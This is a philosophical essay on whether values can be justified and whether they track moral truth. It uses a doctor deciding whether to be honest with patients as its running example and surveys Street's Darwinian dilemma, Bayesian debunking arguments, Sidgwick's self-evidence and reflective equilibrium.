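A reason to want people to be honest is also not a reason to be honest with everyone. Doctors could share information well and never quarrel because they always told one another the truth, yet still deceive their patients to protect one another. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, finds this problem in Kitcher, who hopes that ethics will grow into a "cosmopolitan" morality covering all human beings. Kitcher starts by saying that ethics remedies failures of altruism in order to avoid their social costs, but at other times he writes as if its function were to remedy those failures whether or not they have such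 costs. A group can avoid the social costs by being fair to its own members and ruthless to everyone else. Only the second, broader function requires concern for outsiders, and Buchanan argues that Kitcher never explains how the first became the second.

One could reply that groups depend on one another too. Copp counts peaceful relations with neighbours among a society's needs, and doctors who are deceptive will eventually lose their patients' trust. This gives a group reason to be honest with outsiders who can retaliate or take their business elsewhere. The reason is much weaker when a patient is dying, has no family and will never find out about the deception. Yet Ana thinks she owes him the truth as much as she owes it to anyone.

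A value can also persist after it stops serving its function. Queloz notes that a society might reward truthfulness so systematically that it no longer needs people to value truth for itself. Suppose Ana's hospital recorded every consultation and used software that caught every lie. Selfish doctors would then be as reliable as she is. Should she stop caring about honesty for its own sake?

Williams wouldn't have to say so. He thinks there is more than one reason to value truthfulness, and that people have found new ones over time. A liberal society, for example, needs truthful accounts of its past, which a band of hunters would not have needed. So Ana can keep valuing honesty after it stops serving one function, provided she has other reasons to value it. But if those reasons would be enough even when honesty no longer did anything useful, the value's force probably came mostly from them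 before, too.

### If what you should do left you cold

Realists don't have to derive reasons from functions, so they can say that Ana owes the dying patient the truth whatever society needs. But they face a different difficulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether it could be true that you should do something even if it didn't appeal to you at all, however well you understood it.

If normative facts are entirely independent of what people care about, it seems that everyone could have most reason to make as much helium as possible. Scientists and philosophers could discover this, check the proof and understand it completely, yet still see nothing attractive in helium. They might make it out of duty, or they might ignore the discovery and go back to their families. Carlsmith calls the view that allows this "externalist" realism, because on this view someone can fully understand what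 she should do without being moved to do it.

One reader answered that he would treat his indifference as a fault in himself and try to fix it. Carlsmith thinks a realist can sensibly say this, but he finds something odd in the idea that people who understand everything about helium could still be cut off from what is good about it. They have no missing fact to look for, yet they still lack whatever would make them care.

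Functional accounts avoid this kind of alienation when they rest on things people already need or want, such as water and reliable information. Carlsmith finds a similar advantage in a view closer to Lewis's, on which what you should do depends on what you would care about if you understood everything. You might not yet see why you should do something, but you would if you were wiser. However, the view implies that a creature that cared only about making paperclips, and would still care only about that after perfect reflection, should make paperclips. We could fight it or bargain with it, but we couldn't say that it had made a mistake.

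"Internalist" realism is meant to keep both advantages. On this view, what is good doesn't depend on anyone's concerns, but anyone who fully understood it would come to care about it. If honesty is good, then Ana's colleague would be drawn to it once he fully understood what was good about it. Carlsmith finds this view intuitively appealing and expects that many people hope for something like it, but he finds it very hard to make sense of. Learning a fact usually moves us by connecting with something we already want, as when a thirsty person learns where the well is. Internalist realism requires facts that could give the colleague a new concern even if they connected with nothing he already wanted, and Carlsmith thinks we don't have even a rudimentary picture of how that would work.

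## Checking where the value came from

Ana's teachers at medical school taught her to value honesty. If other teachers could just as easily have taught her to tell kind lies, she may be right only by luck. Her value tracks the good only if she holds it because it is correct and would tend not to hold it if it weren't. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't track the temperature, even though its reading is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees.

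### The cat and the proton

Gilbert Harman pressed this doubt in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) by comparing two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton!" A passer-by sees hoodlums set fire to a cat and thinks that they are doing wrong. Both rely on background beliefs, since someone who knew no physics would see only a streak. But as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) explain, Harman held that an observation supports a theory only when the theory's truth is part of the best explanation of it. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton. We can explain the passer-by's thought using only the burning cat and the moral beliefs she brought with her, without supposing that burning the cat really is wrong.

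Nicholas Sturgeon replied that we should ask what the passer-by would have thought if the act had not been wrong. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), set out his reasoning. The act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it hadn't been wrong, it wouldn't have been cruel. The hoodlums might have been petting the cat instead, and she wouldn't have condemned them. Sturgeon also thought that moral facts explain events, for instance that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved.

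This is a good reply about particular judgements. Suppose Ana thinks that she wronged a patient yesterday by misleading him. If she hadn't wronged him, she wouldn't have misled him, and so she wouldn't now think that she had wronged him. But Sturgeon assumes that misleading a patient wrongs him. That is legitimate, because physicists also take theories for granted when they interpret a vapour trail. Ana, though, is asking about the principle that misleading a patient wrongs him, which she got from her teachers.

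### What an upbringing is evidence of

We can put the worry in numbers. Suppose Ana sets aside her attachment to honesty and gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that honesty is good in itself. She then treats the fact that she values it as evidence. Let *g* be the probability that her upbringing would have instilled honesty if honesty is good in itself, and *n* the probability that it would have done so if honesty isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences,

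new credence = (0.5 × *g*) / (0.5 × *g* + 0.5 × *n*)

| *g* | *n* | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If her upbringing would have made her honest with probability 0.9 whether or not honesty is good, then her valuing honesty is no evidence that it is good, and her credence that it is stays at 0.5. If the probability is 0.9 when honesty is good and 0.6 when it isn't, her credence rises to 0.6. The last row describes someone whose school was chosen by a coin toss. Only the ratio of *g* to *n* matters, so a value she was almost bound to acquire can be as poor evidence as one she acquired by chance.

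Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* uses the same formula, with a person's moral intuition as the evidence. A "debunking" argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Yeo points out that such an argument affects only people who had given their intuitions some weight, and that it gives them reason to lower their confidence by some amount, rather than to bring it below a fixed level. If Ana had other grounds for a credence of 0.8 in honesty, learning that *g* and *n* were equal would leave her credence at 0.8.

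*n* raises a difficulty because philosophers generally think that basic truths about value are necessary. If honesty is good in itself, it couldn't have failed to be good. On the standard theory, any conditional whose "if" part is impossible is trivially true. It is therefore true that Ana wouldn't have valued honesty if it weren't good, and equally true that she would have. So we can't find out whether her value tracks the good by asking what she would have valued in that case.

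Yeo answers in a note that credences can reflect our own uncertainty, and that we can be uncertain about necessary truths. This seems right. The number 7,919 is either necessarily prime or necessarily not, but someone who hasn't worked it out can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that it is. If their phone displays "prime" for every number, its answer gives them no evidence. They can discover this by testing the phone on numbers they already know about, without imagining a world where 7,919 has different factors. To test her upbringing in the same way, Ana would need some values she already had good grounds to accept or reject.

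### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues that realists can't rely on any such values, because natural selection has influenced them all. By "realists" she means anyone who thinks some truths about value are stance-independent.

Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to go ahead would soon die. In every culture, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could have taken a favour as a reason to harm whoever did it, but we don't find that among people's deepest values. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that such tendencies are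 older than language.

Street thinks evolution influenced our values indirectly. People probably don't inherit the judgement that one ought to repay help, but our ancestors could inherit an unreflective tendency to feel called on to repay it. Our considered judgements grew out of such tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called on to kill another male's offspring, and our morality would be very different.

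Street admits that this history is speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about it and about a similar history proposed by the philosopher Richard Joyce. According to *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, we can't yet tell whether morality evolved in a way that would debunk it, and this uncertainty may itself be a reason for scepticism. Honesty isn't one of Street's examples, and Ana's teachers probably did more than her genes to instil it. But Street says one could build the same dilemma from any influence extensive enough, so her argument doesn't depend on natural selection in particular.

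Her second premise is that realists must say whether these influences had any relation to the truths about value. If they had none, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It could end up in so many other places that reaching Bermuda would be extraordinary luck. Likewise, our values would probably be mostly mistaken.

Street accepts that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But we reflect on a value by judging it against our other values, and if natural selection distorted all of them, we are trying to correct one distorted value with others. Ana might test her honesty against her respect for patients, but she would then have to ask where that respect came from.

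The realist's other option is to say that the influences were related to the truth. Street thinks this must mean that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable. She compares this "tracking account" with an "adaptive link account", on which valuing certain things helped our ancestors simply by making them behave in useful ways. Parents who thought they should care for their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not that belief was true.

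Street gives three reasons to prefer the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is clearer, because we can see why noticing a predator helped our ancestors survive, but not why noticing a non-natural truth about value would have, since such a truth couldn't physically harm them. It also explains more. People tend to think it is acceptable to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and we can easily see how this tendency could have helped their ancestors reproduce. A realist who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw the truth.

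Some realists still defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) answers three objections to it and concludes that it is more plausible than most people assume. Naturalists are best placed to defend it, because if goodness is an ordinary natural property, our ancestors could have noticed it as they noticed fires and cliffs. But naturalists must also be right about which natural property goodness is, and Street thinks the same doubt applies to that judgment. She doesn't count Railton as a realist, because what a fully informed Ana would want for her actual self could change with Ana's attitudes.

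Whether the dilemma works also depends on how a realist understands truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that Scanlon's recent realism avoids the dilemma as Street stated it, because it treats truth as specific to each domain and so needs no tracking relation. The paper also argues that another version of the dilemma defeats it.

### Giving up realism instead

Street concludes that no standard independent of us makes our values right or wrong, not that our values are mistaken. On the constructivist view she sketches, whether Ana has a reason to be honest depends on whether her judgement that she has one would survive in "reflective equilibrium", the state she would reach by testing all her evaluative judgements against one another. Natural selection gave people the attitudes they start from, but that is no threat on this view, because truths about value depend on those attitudes wherever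 they came from.

People can still be wrong on this view. A man who believes he may treat outsiders badly is mistaken if he would give up that belief after examining it in light of his other values. Ana could be right about honesty if she would still value it after the same kind of examination. But her colleague might still prefer kind lies after examining that preference in light of his own values, and then honesty wouldn't be a true direction for him. Kantymir (2016) objects in *Varieties of Objectivity* that personal values can't adequately account for the authority of moral claims.

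It is also unclear whether the evidence supports Street's conclusion over scepticism. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, imagines that someone tells us about a new species of bird and we then learn he is a pathological liar. We would stop believing in the bird rather than decide that facts about birds depend on what we believe. Similarly, if Ana finds that nothing connects her values with the good, it seems she could doubt her values rather than realism. Street answers that it is absurd to suppose that most of our values are mistaken, so we should reject whatever implies that they are. This gives someone who is surer of her values than of realism a strong reason to reject realism, but a realist who is equally sure of both will look for a mistake in the dilemma.

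### Survival is good, so evolution did well

Many realists deny that values can match the truth only by tracking it or by luck. A third factor might explain both our values and the truths they match. For Enoch, this factor is the goodness of survival. Natural selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive. If survival is good, selection pushed them towards things that really were good, even though none of them perceived any fact about goodness. Erik Wielenberg gives a similar account of rights. On his account, anyone who can believe that she has rights has the mental capacities that give her rights, so anyone who believes she has rights is correct. *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke 2020) rejects such replies and lists seventeen philosophers who have advanced or defended them.

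An obvious objection is that these accounts assume what is in question. Street compares natural selection to a careless hypnotist who makes you believe that Rutherford Hayes was the twentieth US president (he was the nineteenth). You couldn't reassure yourself by reasoning that Hayes was the twentieth president, so the hypnotist happened to get it right. Enoch has to assume that survival is at least somewhat good, which natural selection would have led him to think whether or not it was true.

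Even if we grant the assumption, it helps Ana less than it helps someone who values staying alive. Honesty helps people cooperate, and cooperation helps them survive, so if survival is good, honesty is good as a means to it. But Ana thinks honesty is good in itself, so she needs a third factor closer to honesty. Perhaps patients' ability to run their own lives gives them a claim to the truth and also makes them resent doctors who lie, and doctors came to value honesty because of that resentment. This would explain both why the value is correct and why doctors hold it. But it assumes that the ability gives patients a claim to the truth, which her colleague might deny.

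Realists often say we can safely assume that pain, at least, is bad. Street asks what they mean by pain. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a miracle drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. If the sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to believe he has any reason to stop it for its own sake. If it counts as pain only when he dislikes it, its badness depends partly on his attitude. The second option is less damaging to realism than Street suggests, because a realist can agree that pain is bad only because the sufferer dislikes it and still hold that this would be true even if nobody thought so.

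### Setting everything aside

The complaint about circularity may be too strong, because it would also count against our senses. We can't show that they are reliable without using what we have learned through them. We can check our eyes against our ears, but someone who distrusts all her senses at once has nothing to check them against, and she has also lost her evidence for evolution. Vavova concludes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that we can't demand an independent reason to trust a whole class of beliefs before we may keep them. A debunker has to give us good reason to think those beliefs are mistaken.

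Vavova argues that Street's history doesn't provide such a reason. If we set aside every belief about what is good, we can't tell whether the values natural selection favoured differ from the correct ones. For all we would know, goodness might consist in reproducing. If we keep some moral beliefs, such as that racism is wrong, we can see that natural selection sometimes favoured mistaken values. But then a realist may also keep the belief that pain is bad, and use it to argue that natural selection often favoured correct ones.

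This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have shown that our values are probably wrong, but it is less clear that it entitles us to keep holding them as before. Suppose a man believes that a distant planet has eleven moons, and then learns that he got the number from a roulette wheel while under hypnosis. He should give up the belief, even though nothing he knows about the planet suggests a different number. A defender of Vavova can reply that he does know something relevant, namely that roulette wheels have no connection with moons. Street thinks we also know that natural selection has no connection with independent truths about value. Street and Vavova disagree about whether we can know this without any view about what is valuable.

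### Could we easily have been wrong?

Clarke-Doane asks what kind of luck would be worrying. *Modal Security* (2020) defines two relevant conditions on belief. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, we wouldn't still have held it using the same method. It is safe if we couldn't easily have had a false belief on the matter using that method.

If basic truths about value are necessary, true beliefs in them are trivially sensitive, for the same reason that made *n* puzzling. We could try to make sense of impossible suppositions, but then far too many beliefs would be insensitive, including our beliefs about arithmetic, which we would probably still have held if the truths of arithmetic had been different.

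People who use debunking arguments against morality often hope that these arguments don't also undermine arithmetic. If there is one lion to the left and one to the right, a creature that thinks one and one make zero may leave the bushes and get eaten, so the truth of "1 + 1 = 2" seems to explain why believing it was useful. Clarke-Doane answers that the explanation requires only a fact of logic about lions, not a fact about numbers. He thinks debunking arguments undermine mathematics if they undermine morality, which is a problem for anyone who accepts them only for morality.

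That leaves safety. If natural selection was bound to give us our basic moral beliefs, we couldn't easily have had different ones. And if those beliefs are true, they are necessarily true, so we couldn't easily have been wrong. The more firmly natural selection fixed our beliefs, the safer they are. Clarke-Doane argues that debunkers therefore can't use a history in which natural selection fixed our beliefs to show that we might easily have been mistaken. He doesn't claim that this history is true.

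He adds that their arguments fail if a principle he calls Modal Security is true, though he leaves open whether it is. According to this principle, information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. There seem to be counterexamples. Suppose a hypnotist with a lifelong obsession was always going to make you believe that a certain hundred-digit number is prime. If it is prime, your belief is safe, because the number couldn't easily have been composite and the hypnotist couldn't easily have made you believe something else. But you should surely stop believing it once you learn about him. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) rejects the principle on the ground that knowledge may be an achievement, in which case new information can undermine a belief without casting doubt on its sensitivity or safety.

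The calculation from upbringing supports the critics. If Ana was certain to value honesty whether or not it is good, *g* and *n* are both 1 and her credence stays at 0.5. Safety can reassure her only if she already has grounds to think honesty is good. Her case is also worse than the one Clarke-Doane describes, because another medical school could easily have taught her something else.

### Doubting one value at a time

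Most people who use these arguments, including Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, want to cast doubt only on particular intuitions. For example, most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save them. Greene thinks this is because our ancestors evolved an aversion to "up close and personal" violence, while levers and switches are too recent for us to have evolved an aversion to killing with them. Singer adds that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only two hundred years ago. They conclude that we should distrust the intuition against pushing and rely on utilitarian reasoning, which counts everyone's welfare equally.

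Vavova thinks the evolutionary history either is unnecessary or casts doubt on too much. If we already believe that pushing and diverting don't differ morally, we know without any history that the intuition is mistaken. Berker had also made this point. If we need the history, it threatens the utilitarians' view too. Guy Kahane notes that concern for everyone is a reasoned extension of the concern for relatives and friends that natural selection may have given us. If that origin makes our concern for relatives and friends suspect, then concern for everyone is suspect as well.

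The second criticism is fair, but the first is too quick. Some people suspect that pushing is worse because it uses a person's body as a means, and they treat their intuition as evidence of this. They should become less confident if the intuition turns out to respond to physical contact and not to using someone. But evidence about what triggers the intuition now is what would persuade them, and the intuition's ancient history adds little to that evidence.

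Vavova gives a similar example of a check that works. In a well-known experiment, identical CVs did better under stereotypically white names than under stereotypically black ones. Even without knowing why the bias evolved, a recruiter who learns this has reason to distrust her impression that Emily is a better candidate than Lakisha, because she already believes that names are irrelevant to the job.

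A selective check therefore works only if the cause affected the suspect value but not the values we use to judge it, and if those other values imply that the cause is irrelevant. Ana's colleague might notice that he lies only when patients cry in front of him and is quite blunt in his letters. He doesn't think a patient's right to the truth depends on whether he has to watch them cry, so he has reason to suspect that what he calls kindness is partly squeamishness.

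Ana can use such a check to estimate *g* and *n*. Suppose she lists ten practices that she has reason to think good, on grounds she didn't get from her teachers, and finds that they insisted on nine of them. She then lists ten that she has reason to think bad, such as never contradicting a senior doctor, and finds that they insisted on six. If honesty is a typical case, *g* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.6, and her credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If they had insisted on nine of the bad practices as well, their teaching would be no evidence at all, but she would still have no reason to think that kind lies are better. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* argues that a debunking argument gives us reason to withhold judgement, not to deny what we believed.

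Ana can fill in the two lists only while she trusts some of her other values. Vavova proposes as a rule of thumb that a debunking argument gets weaker as it becomes more ambitious, because it takes away more of what we would need to assess it. If Ana doubts all her values, both lists are blank, and she can't estimate how reliable her upbringing was. Vavova points out that she then has no evidence that it misled her. Street points out that she also has no independent evidence that it didn't. Whether she may still trust her values depends on whether a fundamental value needs support from outside her values.

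## Justifying a value that rests on no other

Ben, the doctor who told the truth so that patients would take their medicine, could justify his honesty by pointing to their health. Ana's honesty is fundamental, so when her colleague asks why it is good, she seems to have no further reason to give.

### Where the reasons run out

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give any reason. Hume concludes that such questions have to stop at something people desire for its own sake because it agrees with human feeling.

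Hume's chain traces the purpose each thing serves. Even where it ends, there can be evidence that the last purpose is good. Avoiding pain may serve no further end, but we can still ask how the man knows that pain is bad. Similarly, Ana may have grounds for believing that honesty is good even if it serves no further end.

Sceptics argue that Ana can't have any justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) sets out their argument, which goes back to the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus. Suppose Ana supports her belief about honesty with the belief that patients are entitled to run their own lives. The second belief can justify the first only if it is justified itself, so she needs a third belief to support the second, and so on. Her chain of reasons can go on forever, circle back to a belief she has already used, or stop at a belief that nothing else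 supports.

A few philosophers defend endless chains of reasons in general, but *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* (Sparks, 2018) reports that nobody defends them for morality. Circular reasoning seems no better, because anyone who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the premise that repeats it. Stopping at a belief that has no further reason behind it seems arbitrary. In the Encyclopedia's example, Louise believes that eating meat is wrong, Thelma believes that it isn't, and each knows what the other thinks. It is hard to accept that both may keep their beliefs when neither can give a reason for them, and the same is true of Ana and her colleague.

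Some philosophers, known as contextualists, reply that a chain of reasons may stop wherever the people in a conversation agree. But then if everyone at Ana's hospital approved of kind lies, their agreement would justify the colleague, even though they could all be wrong.

The argument applies to every belief, so it doesn't show that values are harder to justify than anything else. Ana couldn't complete the chain behind her belief that a scan shows a tumour either. But beliefs about tumours eventually rest on what people see, and two radiologists who disagree can order another scan. The value of honesty has no equally obvious check. Doubt about objective values is also harder to ignore, because serious philosophers such as Mackie believe there are none, while hardly anyone believes that a demon is feeding us false experiences.

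How much this matters depends on which alternatives Ana needs to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who is justified in thinking that he should tell his children the truth rather than lie to them, but not in thinking that he should tell them the truth rather than keep quiet. Ana might likewise have good reasons to prefer the truth to a comforting lie, but no answer to someone who thinks that nothing is right or wrong. Her reasons may be enough for deciding what to say to a patient, but she would also need that answer to show that honesty is a true direction.

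### Examining values a few at a time

In a December 2025 episode of Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and Callard disagree about whether a person can examine her values at all. Hanson thinks she should. People pick up values from parents, films and friends over a short life and rarely consider the alternatives, so they should expect to hold some they would be better off without. He accepts that nobody can examine all her values at once, but the same is true of beliefs, and we still test those by holding most of them fixed and questioning one.

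He suggests several tests. Ana can compare her choices in similar cases and see whether they fit together, or work out a value's consequences and see whether they horrify her. She can spend time with people who care about other things. She can also look at how her values have changed when she examined them in the past. If they have often changed a lot, she should expect more large changes and look for methods that would find them.

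Hanson gives an example from his own life. He used to value libertarian policies and assumed that they were compatible with a culture's ability to adapt and survive. When he studied cultural evolution, he noticed that the adaptive cultures of the past hadn't been very libertarian. He then had to rank the two values for the first time, and he now cares less about libertarianism.

Callard objects that each of these tests relies on a value that the person isn't questioning. Someone who tests her values for consistency must value consistency. Finding a conflict also doesn't tell her how to resolve it. Callard loves buying dresses and wants space in her bedroom, and she can discover that these conflict without learning which to give up. If she decides by appealing to something she values more, she leaves that value unquestioned. Callard expects such changes to be shallow, since a person will eventually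 reach what matters most to her and dislike the thought of changing it.

Callard also thinks that "doubting" is the wrong word. To doubt something is to ask whether it is true, and a value consists partly of desires and emotions, which aren't true or false. She thinks values have no equivalent of Descartes' search for one belief that would survive every doubt. On her view, we improve our values by coming to appreciate more fully something whose worth we only dimly see. At school she collected books. At college she realised that she loved them for their ideas, and the physical books stopped mattering to her because she had found something better, not because she had found an argument against them.

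Callard is right that every test leaves some value unquestioned, but it need not be the same value each time. If five partners in a firm check one another's accounts, each check relies on the honesty of the partner doing it, but every partner's accounts are checked. Ana can likewise test her honesty against her respect for patients, and later do the reverse. This method has the weakness Street found in reflection, since mistaken values could support one another, just as five dishonest partners could approve one another's accounts.

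Callard's point about truth is less convincing, because on her own account valuing something includes a disposition to believe that it is valuable. Ana can doubt that belief even if she can't doubt her feelings. Callard also says that people who change their values properly are trying to make them represent more accurately what is valuable. This implies that values can be inaccurate, so she still relies on something like truth.

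Hanson denies that adding and subtracting are different processes, since both amount to giving some things more weight and others less. He says he stopped chasing conventional status partly because he came to care about other things, and partly because he had met high-status people and seen that they got less out of it than he had hoped. Callard describes this as a single change, in which he learned to care about insight and came to want status only as a reward for it. Her description fits, but his disappointment seems to have been a separate discovery, one that a person could surely make before finding anything better.

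A more serious limit of Hanson's tests is that consequences horrify only people who already care about what is being damaged. Suppose the colleague tells a patient that his scan is clear, and the patient puts off visiting his daughter until the summer but dies before then. The colleague may be appalled, because he cares about how his patients spend their last months. But the zealot who sees that his principles lead to burning heretics will be pleased. Hanson's method can therefore correct a person whose other values are mostly sound, but it can't show that those values are sound.

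### Mill's evidence

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill accepts that nobody can prove ultimate ends in the ordinary sense, but he thinks we can find evidence about them. He argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Each person desires his own happiness, so Mill concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. He adds that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the things that are part of it.

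Moore famously objected in *Principia Ethica* that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring". People can desire things that are not worth desiring, such as revenge. If Mill meant to deduce what is worth desiring from what people desire, he made a bad mistake.

Mill's defenders point out that he wrote "evidence" and had already said that strict proof was impossible. On their reading, we can only start from our desires when we ask what is desirable, just as we can only start from our eyes when we ask what is visible. Either can mislead us, and we correct them by looking again. This reading is sensible, but it leaves Mill with a modest argument, especially if people would have had the same desires whether or not what they desired was good.

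Mill thinks people can come to desire virtue for its own sake, as part of their happiness, so Ana could use his method to defend honesty. She would need to find people who have lived with both honesty and kind deception, and who still want honesty when it brings them no other benefit. The case would fail if equally experienced people wanted the opposite. She can probably find patients who want the truth when it can no longer help them, but her colleague can probably find others who would rather not have been told.

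Even if all patients wanted the truth for themselves, the colleague could ask why he should want it for them. Every runner in a race wants to win, but that doesn't mean any of them wants the others to win. Mill also wouldn't have given Ana everything she wants. He called the rule of truthfulness sacred, but he allowed an exception for keeping bad news from someone dangerously ill, if denying it was the only way to spare the person great harm.

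### What self-evidence requires

Another way to end the regress is to find a belief that needs no support. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who understands them properly can see that they are true. He knew that people mistake habits and the opinions of their teachers for self-evident truths, so he set four conditions. The terms of the principle must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, and it must be consistent with everything else we accept as self-evident. The fourth condition is that other competent people must not deny it, which raises the question of how Ana should respond to peers who disagree with her.

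"Doctors should tell patients the truth" is a poor candidate for a value that rests on no other. It isn't clear whether a doctor must volunteer bad news or merely not deny it, or whether a true but misleading answer counts as telling the truth. Sidgwick asked similar questions about truthfulness in general and found no settled answers in common sense. He also observed that most people would lie to a sick person to prevent a dangerous shock. He thought people making such exceptions have to weigh what the lie achieves against the damage to trust, so their reasoning depends on more than the rule against lying.

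The principles Sidgwick did accept are far more abstract. One is that the good of any one person is no more important, "from the point of view of the Universe", than the good of any other. Another is that a difference in time alone gives us no reason to care more about one moment of our lives than another.

Ana could try a more careful principle: if a statement would mislead someone who is relying on you for the truth, that is always some reason not to make it. This is fairly precise, and it doesn't contradict a duty to be kind, because a reason can be outweighed. But her colleague may accept the principle too, and say that kindness outweighs that reason when a patient is terrified. The principle is easier to accept because it leaves out what they disagree about.

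Even principles this cautious can fail. Sparks considers the principle that injuring someone always counts against an act. Those who think criminals deserve to suffer would say that a punishment can be permissible precisely because it injures. Ana should look for similar cases, where misleading someone seems not to matter, or even to count in an act's favour.

Ana should also try rewording her principle. Psychologists have found that how a case is described can change people's moral judgements about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that sceptics use such findings to argue that no moral judgement is justified without further support. If it seems obvious to Ana that she mustn't "deceive" a frightened man but not that she mustn't "spare" him, she may be responding to the word.

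### The patient who asks not to be told

Most moral philosophers now use a different method, which aims at the reflective equilibrium that Street's constructivism appeals to. John Rawls named the method, and Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles. We start with considered judgements, the ones we make when we know the relevant facts, are calm, and don't stand to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that fit and explain these judgements. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, we may revise either.

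Suppose Ana begins with the principle that a doctor should tell every patient the truth about his diagnosis. A man waiting for his results tells her calmly that he doesn't want to know whether his cancer has spread. She is sure it would be wrong to tell him anyway.

| Case | Ana's judgement | "Tell every patient the truth about his diagnosis" | "Never mislead a patient, and tell him what he wants to know" |
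|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks what his scan shows | Tell him | Tell him | Tell him |
| A patient asks not to be told | Don't tell him | Tell him | Don't tell him |
| A son asks her to tell his father, who wants the truth, that the scan is clear | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

She could keep the first principle and decide her judgement about the second case is wrong. Perhaps she only wants to avoid a painful conversation, in which case she does stand to gain from silence. To check, she imagines a case where keeping quiet would be harder for her than telling him, because she would have to watch her words for months. She still thinks she shouldn't tell him, so she revises the principle.

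So far Ana has done little more than make her views consistent. To reach what Rawls called "wide" reflective equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and related theories, such as those about psychology and what people are like. She might explain her new principle by the view that people are entitled to make decisions about their own lives, including what to know. The philosopher Norman Daniels thinks such a view adds support only if it rests partly on judgements other than the ones it is meant to explain. Ana's does, since it also explains why a surgeon mustn't operate on a competent adult who refuses.

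Then a third man says, "If it's bad, tell me it's fine." If only his right to decide matters, Ana may lie to him, because he has asked her to. If she concludes that the lie is acceptable, she has learned that her honesty rests on respect for people's choices and isn't fundamental. If she still thinks the lie would be wrong, honesty involves more than respecting choices, and she has to work out what else it involves.

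The process is going well when her principles give answers she can accept in cases she wasn't thinking of when she formed them. It is going badly when she has to add an exception for each patient her principles don't fit, or when she always revises whichever is easier to give up, the principle or her judgment about the case.

But someone could do all this well and end up with terrible values. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in a 2010 paper, imagine a person whose considered judgements include that we are morally required to kill at random now and then. He follows the method correctly, adjusting everything else to fit. Surely his conclusions aren't reasonable. Kelly and McGrath infer that a person must already be justified in holding the judgements she starts from, so much of the justification comes before the method begins.

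Knight reports that defenders of the method mostly reject this requirement. They think we should decide what counts as a justified judgement during the process, with all the relevant theories in front of us, and not beforehand. This is reasonable advice for Ana, who has no complete theory of justification to apply in advance. It doesn't help with the random killer, because he will decide what counts as justified the same way he decides everything else.

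Baumberger and Brun, who defend a version of the method, require that enough of a person's resulting commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. This excludes the killer if his judgement has no such credibility, but we then need to know where credibility comes from. McPherson (2015) is more critical in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium*. He thinks the method is designed to describe our moral sensibilities, and so can't explain whether or how moral knowledge is possible.

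People can still move far from their starting points. The philosopher Michael DePaul stresses that a person may undergo something like a conversion and reject most of what she first believed. This is more likely if she doesn't discard too much at the start. Rawls suggested setting aside judgements in which we have little confidence. Knight objects that someone on the far right may feel a faint attraction to equality, and if he sets it aside because it is faint, he loses what is most likely to correct his views. Ana's colleague may feel slightly uneasy when a dying patient thanks him for the good news. He should count that unease among his starting points and consider what would explain it.

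### Values supported by values

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Ronald Dworkin argues that only further value judgements can support a value judgement, so it is a mistake to look for support outside our values. No discovery about brains, evolution or the structure of the universe could show that honesty is good, or that it isn't, unless we combined it with some claim about what matters. If a value judgement is true, it is true because of the case we can make for it, not because it matches some special kind of object. On this view, Ana's failure to find outside support doesn't count against the value she holds.

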